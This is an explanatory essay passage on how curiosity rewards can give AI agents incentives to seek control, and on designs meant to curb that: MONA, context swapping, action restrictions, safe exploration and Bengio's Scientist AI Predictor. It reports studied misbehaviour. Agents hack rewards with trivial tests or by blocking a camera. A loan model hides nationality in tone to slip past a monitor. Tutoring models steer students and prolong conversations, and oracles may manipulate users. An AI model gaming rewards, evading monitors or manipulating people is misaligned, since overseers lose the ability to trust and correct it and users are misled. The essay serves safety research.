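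One variant, which comes closer to curiosity, rewards the agent for the accuracy of the *operator's* forecasts, so the agent gets more reward by teaching him things that help him predict events. Cohen and colleagues warn that without the box, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. The reward is for knowledge with or without the box, and only the box and the short horizon keep it from giving the agent a reason to seek control.

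### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

*MONA*, a training method from Google DeepMind, needs no sealed room. It trains the agent to maximise the reward of its next step only, and gets foresight from an overseer who judges how useful each step is likely to be later on. The agent picks the action with the largest sum

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval.

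In the example of the key, staying at the shelf earns 1 bit now and setting off for the key earns nothing. A one-step robot sets off only if the overseer's approval for setting off exceeds its approval for staying by more than 1 bit. The overseer, not the robot, therefore decides whether the extra learning justifies the extra control. *MONA* confirms this with the path test for incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a one-step agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its immediate reward and its approval.

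*MONA* tests its method against reward hacks that take at least two steps. A reward hack earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. In each experiment, the method and ordinary reinforcement learning used exactly the same feedback and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The *MONA* agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

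In the second, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used its summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat this limit, although a monitor found almost no mentions of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone. Given two otherwise identical applications, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's unfavourably. The *MONA* agent scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

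The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to a test of control-seeking. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode if the hole is in view when the box goes in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score twice. In the released results, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With *MONA*, the agent hacked the reward in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Lengthening the horizon brought the hacking back. *MONA* also stopped the hacking in an agent that hacked every time at the start of training.

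The overseer has to base its approval on what it predicts an action will lead to, rather than on the observed outcome. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to convey the nationality without the monitor catching it, and this influenced the copy's decisions. If the overseer watches how things turn out and rewards each step accordingly, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

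A one-step horizon also doesn't rule out every long plan. An agent may complete the first part of one by accident, if that part happens to earn a high reward by itself. For instance, if the key hangs beside a gauge that is worth reading, the robot will end up beside the key without planning to. *MONA* treats such accidents as much less dangerous than a deliberate search for long plans, and I see no reason to disagree where the overseer would notice them.

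The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A robot's step might be moving one metre, while a software agent's might be running a program for an hour. The method in *MONA* can't prevent a hack that fits inside a single step, so the paper advises designers to keep steps safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, the steps may have to be very small.

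### Could an overseer approve informative steps?

The method in *MONA* could apply to curiosity, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The immediate reward could be the information gained in the current step, and the overseer could approve steps that prepare for later observations. On the building site, the overseer might approve a trip to fetch the drill but not a trip to the fenced-off corner.

Planning only one step ahead would weaken the agent's reason to win over the people who approve its experiments, because it wouldn't count the bits it would gain later from a new experiment. The agent would still have a reason to make its present step look good, because approval is part of its present reward.

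The overseer also has to know which steps will be informative. If the overseer waited to see what the agent learned, approval would depend on outcomes and the long-range incentive would return. Using the agent's own world model to predict the total future gain would have much the same effect. For a ten-step episode, the model would predict 70 bits for fetching the key and 10 for the shelf, so an overseer who used those figures as approval would send the robot after the key, just as a long horizon would. The overseer therefore has to make some judgement of their own about what is worth learning and at what risk.

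An overseer will therefore not approve an experiment whose value only the agent can foresee. *MONA* accepts this drawback and gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the original experiment's perfect approval with approval from a program that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence, because an agent that seldom pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two.

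Other recent work gives developers reasons unrelated to safety for rewarding single steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, explains that a single reward at the end of a task becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks get longer. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) divides long texts into segments and rewards each one, which improved the writing and the efficiency of training at comparable budgets. But rewarding steps is only half of *MONA*'s method. The ordinary agents in its experiments also received rewards at every step, and they learned to hack because the training still passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

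### When something else selects for the long term

An agent trained with a strictly one-step method can still act for the long term. A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent page, and a model may already tend to plan ahead because of earlier training. The method in *MONA* removes a reason for an agent to make long plans, but the agent can still make them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found another way for long-range incentives to return. They studied population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side. At regular intervals, a program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with random changes to the settings that govern how they learn. Each agent may be trained to maximise only its next reward, but the program selects agents by how well they do over time.

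In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own future self. These are its rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more immediate reward, whatever it did last time. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating, like fetching the key, lowers reward now and raises it later, so an agent with a discount factor of zero should always defect. Agents that learned on their own almost always defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

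This happened even when the program compared the agents on a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already getting the benefit and looks better than a habitual defector. A standard learning method with no outer selection made a similar mistake. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although its discount factor was zero.

In a second test, which bears directly on world models, a program has to predict two random numbers, and its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Programs that learned on their own gave their best guess for both numbers. Under population-based training, programs often gave up accuracy on the second number to stop the first from varying, much as an agent might pin down a ball to be sure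 where it is.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The agents rotate through separate copies of the environment, so whatever one agent invests in a copy benefits the next agent to arrive there. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although in one arrangement, with ten agents and replacement after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further, and swapping did not prevent this.

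These are toy environments, but the mechanism doesn't need a special algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a hundred one-step curious robots, runs each for 1,000 steps and copies the one that has learned the most. A robot that stays at the shelf will have gained 1,000 bits. One that happens to leave and find the key at the start will have gained 9,970, so the laboratory will copy that one. The next generation will be more inclined to fetch keys, even though nobody has lengthened the robots' planning horizon. Consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues require for their predictor, forbids this kind of selection as well as direct updates.

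Context swapping would help the laboratory only if the copies of the environment were separate. The laboratory could arrange this by rotating its robots among a hundred test rooms, each with its own key. But agents that all work on the same internet, or inside the same company, would share whatever control any one of them gained.

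## Can an agent be allowed to look but not to change anything?

A designer can also restrict the agent's action set, the list of things it can do, without changing the reward or the planning horizon. A curious robot with a camera and no arms may have a good reason to get the key to the locked room, but it can't pick the key up.

### Five action sets, from tightest to loosest

| The agent may | What it can learn | Leverage that remains |
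|---|---|---|
| Choose which stored data to read | Whatever somebody has already recorded | Very little until somebody acts on its conclusions |
| Aim a sensor | Whatever happens within the sensor's reach | Little, unless people behave differently when watched |
| Ask questions | What people know and are willing to say | Influence over the people who answer |
| Run simulations | What its world model already implies | Computing power, and plans ready for use |
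| Run experiments judged safe or reversible | How the world responds to the allowed actions | Whatever the allowed actions add up to |

The order is rough because a simulation disturbs nobody and a question might, but simulations let the agent rehearse actions that the more restrictive sets rule out.

Some language-model agents already learn by choosing what to read. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a model for each search according to how much the retrieved documents raise its confidence in the right answer, compared with documents retrieved for unrelated questions. Software can restrict an agent to reading, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the prompt allows unlimited searches, but the surrounding program stops the model after four turns and sends every search to the same fixed collection of documents. Such an agent has slightly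 more freedom than a predictor trained on data that somebody else picked, but reading the documents doesn't change them.

Curiosity can also steer a camera. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013), a simulated camera that saw 32 × 32 pixels at a time moved over a still picture of 512 × 512 pixels. The researchers compared random movement with controllers that sought high prediction error, low prediction error or learning progress. None of the controllers could change the picture.

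A simulation can't teach the agent anything that its world model doesn't already contain. The agent with the box and the button could press the button a thousand times in simulation and learn nothing new about the real wiring. But it could work out which real experiment would teach it the most.

### Separate policies for looking and moving

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, built agents that look and move under separate policies. At each step, the agent chooses a motor action, aᵐ, and a sensory action, aᵒ. The motor action affects which state comes next, and the sensory action affects only what the agent observes of the current state, s:

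p(s′ | s, aᵐ) and p(o | s, aᵒ)

The sensory action doesn't appear in the first expression, so by definition looking changes nothing in the world.

The two policies share their image-processing layers and their reward, which is the task reward minus a penalty for unhelpful views. Another network predicts from two successive images which motor action the agent took between them, and the penalty is 1 minus the probability it gives to the true action. A probability of 0.9 therefore means a penalty of 0.1. If the camera was pointing elsewhere and the probability is only 0.25, the penalty rises to 0.75.

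Shang and Ryoo tested this design on five simulated robot-arm tasks. In wiping a table, its best version scored 74.1, compared with 12.4 for an agent that used one policy for both kinds of action and 49.4 for an agent given the best hand-picked view. In opening a door, the scores were 291.0, 22.8 and 240.6, in the same order. But in the easier tasks of lifting and stacking blocks, an agent using a camera mounted on the robot's hand scored more than twice as much as any version of the design.

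The researchers also tested the method on 26 Atari games, giving the agent a movable window of 50 × 50 pixels on an 84 × 84 picture. When the agent also had a coarse view of the rest of the picture, it beat an agent that saw everything sharply in 13 of the games. Separating the two policies therefore doesn't seem to reduce the agent's capability much, and it often helps.

### Could curiosity reward only the looking?

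Shang and Ryoo's penalty depends on how clearly the camera shows the agent's own movements, so it isn't a curiosity reward. It also affects the motor policy, which is penalised less for movements that are easy to recognise on camera.

They report that the sensory policy usually fails to learn from this extra signal alone. The door-opening score fell to 175.4 when the two policies no longer shared a reward, from at least 243.3 in the versions with a shared reward. The block-lifting score rose to 107.2, from at most 88.8, so the shared reward isn't always an advantage.

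A reward closer to curiosity has, on its own, trained a policy for moving a camera. *Emergence of Exploratory Look-Around Behaviors through Active Observation Completion* (2019) rewards camera movements that make the unseen parts of the surroundings easier to predict. The resulting policy gathers images that are useful for tasks such as recognising objects and finding light sources. Shang and Ryoo leave a reward for gathering novel information to future work on their own design.

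A designer could therefore reward the sensory policy for learning and the motor policy only for its task. By the path test for incentives, this would remove the arm's reason to fetch a drill for the sake of learning, though its task might still give it one. The design would have to meet several conditions:

- The two policies need separate reward totals. With a shared total, the arm would have a reason to open cupboards so that the camera had more to see.
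- The camera has to move independently of the arm. Shang and Ryoo note that a camera fixed to a robot's hand or to a moving robot doesn't.
- The camera must not be able to steer the arm. If the motor policy acts on the camera's images, the sensory policy can influence the world by choosing what to show it. An agent that looked several steps ahead could earn more curiosity reward this way.

The designer could meet the last condition by giving the arm its own fixed camera, or by training the sensory policy to maximize only the reward from its next image. Either change would reduce the coordination that made the original design work.

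### Experiments within a safe set

A robot may have to lift a kettle to learn its mass, so looking is not always enough. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent experiment, but only with policies that it can already show to be safe. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode.

The agent doesn't know exactly how the world works, so it considers every world model that fits its data well enough. It may use a policy π if even the worst of these models predicts an acceptable cost:

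max over plausible models f of J(π, f) ≤ d

Here J(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π if model f is correct. This test is harder to pass when the agent knows less about a policy's effects, because the agent has to consider a wider range of costs. The agent first explores with the passing policy that takes it through the situations it is most uncertain about.

Suppose a robot has a limit of 10 units of expected damage per day. Its plausible models predict between 2 and 6 units for drilling one metre deep, and between 4 and 14 for drilling two metres. The robot may drill only the shallow holes, because the highest prediction for the deep ones exceeds the limit, even though the middle estimate is 9. If what it learns from drilling shallow holes narrows the second range to between 6 and 9, the set of allowed actions grows to include drilling two metres deep.

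As and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The agent also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe steps, after a finite number of episodes. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe.
- The world responds smoothly to actions, and the agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable.
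- Small changes in the state or the action change the cost only slightly.
- Random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve.

The number of episodes could be very large. If nothing else changes, doubling an episode's length multiplies the number in the proof by at least 64.

In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no safety penalties while it explored for ten episodes. A version that relied on its average model and an explorer with no safety rule both incurred penalties. The safe agent ended with a somewhat lower reward.

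As and colleagues also tested a version that learns from images, in simulated navigation tasks. It replaces the worst-case calculation with an approximation, and the limit didn't apply during its first 200,000 steps, when it was collecting data. After that, it violated the limit much less than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but earned slightly less reward.

### Newer work on safe exploration

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. The agent tries risky behaviour only inside its learned simulation. In the real world, it adds the harm done so far to the most harm that its next action, followed by cautious behaviour, might still do. If the total exceeds a set limit, the cautious policy takes over, as it would with a limit of 10 when the harm so far is 6 and the rest might add 5.

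The researchers trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier practical methods approximate the worst case in ways that give up the original guarantee. They instead draw a finite number of sample worlds and require a policy to be safe in all of them, with a margin for error. Their guarantee depends on drawing enough samples that at least one is probably close to the real world. In three runs, their real race car also improved on its starting policy without breaking the limit, but it used an approximation based on neural networks.

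Their theory also shows that the agent reaches only policies that connect to its starting set through other safe policies, so it may never find an excellent policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones. Both of these newer methods also assume that somebody resets the system after each episode. That is easy when a car has to be put back at the starting line, but harder when a robot has drilled through a water main.

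These methods limit how much control an agent gains only if the designer penalizes it for gaining control. A robot that loses points only for collisions can still collect every key in the building without losing any points.

### Questions that change the answer

An agent that is only supposed to find things out can still change what it studies. Asking people questions is the clearest example, because answering may change their minds, their plans or how they describe themselves.

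In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. A second model estimated each student's preference from the conversation. The teacher's curiosity reward depended on this estimate.

One version rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. It produced the best teacher for students who preferred hands-on activities and the worst for those who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories, but the teacher still insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and suggest that the teacher was trying to convince the second model that every student was of one type.

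Rewarding accurate estimates worked better. In 63–75% of comparisons, another language model, acting as judge, found these teachers' lessons better adapted to the student than those of a teacher with no curiosity reward. But to calculate this reward, the designer must know the student's true preference, which is easy with simulated students and harder with real ones.

The teacher with no curiosity reward also pushed students towards one style, because its task reward didn't depend on their preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a certainty reward didn't prevent steering, but it is weaker evidence that the reward caused the steering.

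How often the reward arrives matters too. If the second model assigns the student's true preference a probability of 0.9, a reward for accuracy above chance is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on every turn, even if the teacher learns nothing new. Teachers with this kind of reward tended to prolong conversations. Teachers rewarded only for *improvements* in accuracy didn't, because talking longer gave them no extra reward. So an agent that can only talk may still try to hold on to its source of reward.

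There is less evidence from real conversations. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) covers four collections of chats, in which only 17–28% of the assistants' questions invited people to explain, reflect or explore. In most of the collections, people's replies to these questions were longer and more exploratory than their replies to other questions. This is a correlation, and a separate analysis that followed conversations for several turns found no advantage in the first three replies. Borah and colleagues also warn that such questions can steer people or pressure them into revealing private information.

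An agent that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, has a similar kind of influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain control by manipulating their users through the answers.

### Small actions that add up

A restriction that checks one action at a time can miss what many actions achieve together. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers. Although each answer has only two possible values, a series of twenty can convey any of about a million messages (2²⁰). The paper therefore also discusses resetting the oracle after each question, so that it can't build up influence over a series of answers. A full reset would suit a curious agent badly because it would also erase whatever the agent had learned.

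Limits on cost have the same weakness if they reset each episode. In the navigation tasks that As and colleagues used, the limit was 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. A training run of 5 million steps contains 5,000 such episodes, so an agent could incur 125,000 units in total without exceeding its limit. The limit also applies to the average across episodes, so it allows an agent to incur 1,000 units in one episode out of a hundred if it incurs none in the others, because the average is only 10.

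Reversible actions can add up as well. A robot might borrow one tool at a time, each easy to return, and end up holding every tool on the site. A designer could keep a running total across episodes and penalize the robot for the tools it holds, but would have to know in advance which kinds of accumulation matter.

### Wanting a wider action set

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't remove the incentives its reward creates. The drill is still worth 5 bits to the robot on the building site, even if the rules don't allow the robot to have it.

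In safe exploration, designers want the agent to widen its own action set, which it can do by learning. The method of As and colleagues sends the agent towards uncertain situations partly because resolving the uncertainty lets it show that more policies are safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats learning the model and enlarging the safe zone as a single process, and proves that its method keeps improving the model and enlarging the zone until they reach an equilibrium.

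This kind of growth is fairly harmless if the cost measure is right, because the agent gains freedom only by producing evidence that it can use that freedom safely. It would be more worrying if the agent could influence the limit or the people who set it. An agent rewarded for learning would gain from a looser limit even when the evidence didn't justify one.

Vignola and colleagues' method offers a partial remedy, although they introduced it for efficiency. Their agent gets no reward for exploring. It maximises its task reward but must encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty in each episode. Exceeding the minimum earns nothing, and exploration stops when no safe policy can meet it. The agent therefore has no incentive to seek wider access just to learn more, though it may still seek it for its task.

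### Is an incentive harmless without the means?

An incentive to gain control may not matter if the agent can't act on it. For example, an incentive to pick up a drill is harmless in a robot with no arms. The sealed room in Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence is partly based on this idea.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* describes an oracle that never has both an incentive to influence the world through its answers and a way to do so. The oracle switches at random between two modes. In one, people read its answer but its reward is always zero. In the other, it can earn a reward for its answer but nobody reads it.

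This arrangement wouldn't work for a curious agent that learns by asking questions, because people have to read its questions to answer them. It might work for an agent that learns from stored data and then reports its conclusions.

More generally, the reply assumes that the restriction blocks every way the allowed actions could cause something the designer wanted to prevent, including through the people who read the agent's output. It also assumes that this remains true after somebody updates the software or connects a new tool.

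The reply also assumes that the agent's ability is limited. Tests on weaker agents provide little evidence about whether a restriction will hold for an agent that understands it better than its designers do. Ability matters less when the agent physically lacks the means to act. A robot without arms can't lift a drill however clever it is, but if it has arms and a rule against using them, the restriction depends on whatever enforces the rule. Cleverness does help an agent that talks to people, so a restriction that allows only questions relies more on the agent's ability being limited than one that allows only reading.

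The experiments on safe exploration don't test either assumption. Their agents had no way to alter the cost, the limit or the safety rule, and they were much less capable than the best current models. The results are good evidence that these methods reduce accidents during learning, but they don't show what would happen if an agent had both a reason and some ability to loosen its restrictions.

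## Can learning the world model be separated from acting?

A restriction on an agent's actions has to withstand the agent's incentive to get around it. A designer can weaken that incentive by removing the curiosity reward from the part of the system that acts. But something still has to gather the knowledge, so the incentive may just move to another part of the system or to the people around it.

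### An explorer and a worker

The simplest split uses two policies. An explorer gets a curiosity reward for collecting experience, and a worker gets only the task reward and learns from what the explorer found. Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) does this in stages. The explorer seeks situations where several predictors give different forecasts of what will happen next, and its experience trains a world model. After this exploration, somebody specifies a task, and a new policy practises it inside the model. On simulated control tasks learned from images, this policy performed nearly as well as an agent that had the task reward throughout.

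Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) trained the two policies side by side, a method they called decoupled reinforcement learning. They wanted training to be more stable, because a curiosity reward that shrinks as the agent learns keeps changing what a single policy is supposed to maximise. With two policies, the results depended less on the size of the curiosity reward and how fast it faded.

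In the factory with the locked room, the worker gets no reward for reading better gauges, so it has no reason to fetch the key unless the key helps with its task. The explorer still has as much reason to fetch it as before. But the designer can run the explorer somewhere else, such as a practice factory where damage is acceptable, and deploy only the worker.

A practice site is better for learning fixed laws than current states. On spare land, a robot could learn how a drill behaves in wet clay, and that knowledge would hold at the next site. But it would learn none of the 8 bits about the rock under the actual building. To get that information, either the explorer has to visit the real site, with all its incentives, or the worker has to gather it.

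Some of the explorer's behaviour can also carry over to the worker. If the two policies share parts of a network, as Shang and Ryoo's looking and moving policies do, curiosity training shapes both. If they take turns controlling one robot, and the explorer's total reward keeps accumulating after its turn ends, the explorer has a reason to leave the robot beside the locked room. Even if they share only data, an explorer that always carried the key will have collected little data on the factory without the key, so the worker may fetch the key because it has learned no other way to begin.

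### Switching the reward off

A designer could also give a single agent a curiosity reward early in training and remove it later. The agent needs the reward at first because it has not yet learned that information is useful, and it has little chance to learn this if task rewards are as rare as in Montezuma's Revenge. Once it knows a good deal about the world, it has learned from experience that gathering information tends to help it get task rewards, so it no longer needs a separate reward for curiosity.

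Suppose a knowledgeable robot has to lay a foundation, and 64 of the 256 equally likely rock layouts have a cavity under the building. An ordinary foundation over a cavity costs 100 units to repair, and reinforcing the foundation costs 40. Without a survey, the robot does best to lay an ordinary foundation, at an expected cost of 25. If it first finds out whether there is a cavity, it can reinforce only when necessary, which lowers the expected cost to 10. The information is therefore worth 15 units, so the robot has an incentive to get a drill if a survey costs less than that.

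Learning whether there is a cavity resolves 0.81 of the robot's 8 bits of uncertainty. The other 7.19 bits don't help this robot with its task, so it has no further use for the drill, whereas a curious robot would keep drilling. This difference depends on the task, since a robot that had to find every mineral deposit in the region would have about as much reason to gather information as a curious one.

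Curiosity may also need some direction early in training. An agent rewarded for learning anything at all could spend that period studying ripples in a pond and learn nothing about people, language or tools. Starting from a model already trained on human text might avoid both this problem and the need for a curiosity reward. Most of today's language-model agents start this way.

### Habits that outlast the reward

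Setting the curiosity reward to zero doesn't change the agent's policy. If the agent has learned to fetch every key it sees, it will keep fetching keys until further training changes that habit. Training on a task discourages the habit only to the extent that it reduces the agent's reward. An agent that takes three steps to fetch a key in a 1,000-step episode loses about 0.3% of its working time, so the pressure to stop is weak. If the key sometimes helps with the task, training may strengthen the habit.

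Many agents also store an estimate of the future reward from each situation. After the switch, the estimate for "holding the key" still includes the curiosity rewards that used to follow, until new experience corrects it.

More seriously, the agent may have come to want access for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general problem of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. During the curious phase, learning more and getting into more places earn reward together, so we can't tell from the reward alone which the agent has come to pursue.

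The closest evidence on whether retraining helps is encouraging but indirect. One-step training with an overseer's approval removed reward hacking from an agent that had initially hacked every time, and Hudson's scoring rule removed manipulation that models had learned earlier. In both cases, the new training removed the advantage of the old behaviour, whereas switching off curiosity removes only one of the advantages of having a key. A surer method is to discard the curious policy, which removes most of its habits, and train a new policy for the task using the same world model, as Plan2Explore does.

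### A predictor with nothing to explore

The Scientist AI, a design from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, learns from a dataset without an exploring policy at its core. In the 2025 version, one part generates theories to explain the dataset, and another answers questions by averaging over the plausible theories. Training changes only the system's parameters and not the dataset, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent changes the world to increase its reward. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned this into a formal argument focused on the part that answers questions, which they call the Predictor.

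Before training, a program converts every source into "contextualised" statements, which are true or false and come in two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement. Everything else counts as a communication act, meaning that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time. For the box with a button, the conversion might look like this:

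| Source | Statement in the dataset | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A door sensor reads "open" at 10:02 | The door was open at 10:02 | Factual observation |
| The owner's note: "The button works" | The owner wrote on Monday that the button works | Communication act |
| The owner's greeting: "Hello!" | The owner said "Hello!" on Monday | Communication act |

The second statement is true even if the button doesn't work. Whether it works is a separate, unobserved fact, so the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it does. If that probability starts at one half, and the owner describes boxes correctly nine times out of ten, the note raises it to 0.9. A system that learned only to continue the owner's text would learn what the owner tends to write.

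This matters for safety because human writing expresses many goals. If the owner writes "I will do anything to keep this box", a system trained to imitate text may learn to produce such statements and perhaps to act on them. The Predictor would instead use the sentence as evidence about the owner. It would not start from an existing language model, because it could inherit imitated goals from that model.

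Most of what people have recorded is communication acts, so the Predictor might never learn what a plain factual statement means. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to consider the truth of X as one possible cause whenever somebody has claimed X. They expect the system to favor facts as explanations because one fact can account for many people's statements. That is plausible for the boiling point of water, but less so for subjects on which people mostly repeat each other. The 2026 paper also specifies only what the conversion must achieve and doesn't provide a finished program that does it.

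### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from a prior, P₀, and a fixed dataset of n statements, Dₙ:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

The training objective measures the Predictor's distance from this target and is zero only when the two match exactly, so every consistent question has one right answer. If several answers scored equally well, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave.

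Consequence-invariant training also forbids rewarding, ranking or selecting a predictor at any stage because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its released answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, so it can be asked, "What will the price be if the system publishes a forecast of 50?"

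Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the condition, illustrated by a marker on a number line. At each tick, the marker moves one step left or right. The system publishes a probability that the marker will go right, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is perfectly calibrated, so requiring accuracy can't prevent a predictor from steering the marker in either direction.

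The mathematical condition uses left-right symmetry. If the prior treats a future and its mirror image as equally likely, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. Any push to the right at position 5 then requires an equal push to the left at −5, and there can be no push at 0. A predictor that steered the marker to 5 from every position would have to push right at 0, which violates the condition.

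Steering towards 0 satisfies the symmetry condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has and on whether the prior shares them. The condition applies to the training process, so an individual predictor may still start out lopsided by chance. An outsider who saw only the Predictor's answers would find it hard to check whether the condition holds.

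### The guardrail

A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. First the designers describe a harmful event, H. The scaffold then uses the Predictor to compare the probability of H if it releases the answer with the probability if it stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | stay silent)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. If Δ reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer. If α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because its Δ is 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 50% to 51%, because its Δ is only 0.04, although both answers add one percentage point.

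Small increases can add up, as they do in safe exploration. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects add, the total increase is 10. That would raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to about 2%, even though no single answer came near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. They assume that the fully accurate posterior behind the guardrail would stay within an overall limit for the whole period of use, and say that designers must check this separately. For a limited period, designers could divide the overall limit among the answers.

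### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match its target, and its safety would depend on that target. Real training stops earlier, so it might produce an inaccurate predictor whose errors happen to let harm through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

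P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define the two terms, they sort predictors into narrow bands by loss, which is their distance from the target.

- R is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones in the same band, taken from whichever band has the largest share.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, for example, the probability is at most one in a billion. This bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The hard part is showing that R and C are small in practice.

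For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users over 100 risky turns each. The guardrail would have to err in the dangerous direction on all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

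This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the number no longer holds. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that made it overlook slow psychological harm, that flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be at least one in a million for predictors with that loss. Neural networks often make mistakes that share a cause, so I would put little weight on the exponent.

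The argument about C relies on consequence-invariant training. Such training doesn't select for harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be linked to something it does favour, such as simplicity. This is a good reason to expect C to be much smaller than if developers trained the system on results in the world, but it doesn't give a number for C.

Nobody can currently compute either term. Sampling is of limited use for R because only accurate networks matter, and a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors at a given loss and finding many, but failing to find any would be much weaker evidence for the claim.

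The wider argument for the Predictor rests on further assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the prior or the dataset so as to steer what the system does.
- With enough data and computing power, the Predictor approaches its target and understands factual statements as people intend them.
- The designers have described the right harm, and silence is the cautious choice.

It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, groups of predictors that influence one another, and agents built on top of the Predictor. Safety also depends on what the data reveal. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is poisonous, neither an honest Predictor nor the guardrail will identify the danger.

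### Where do new data come from?

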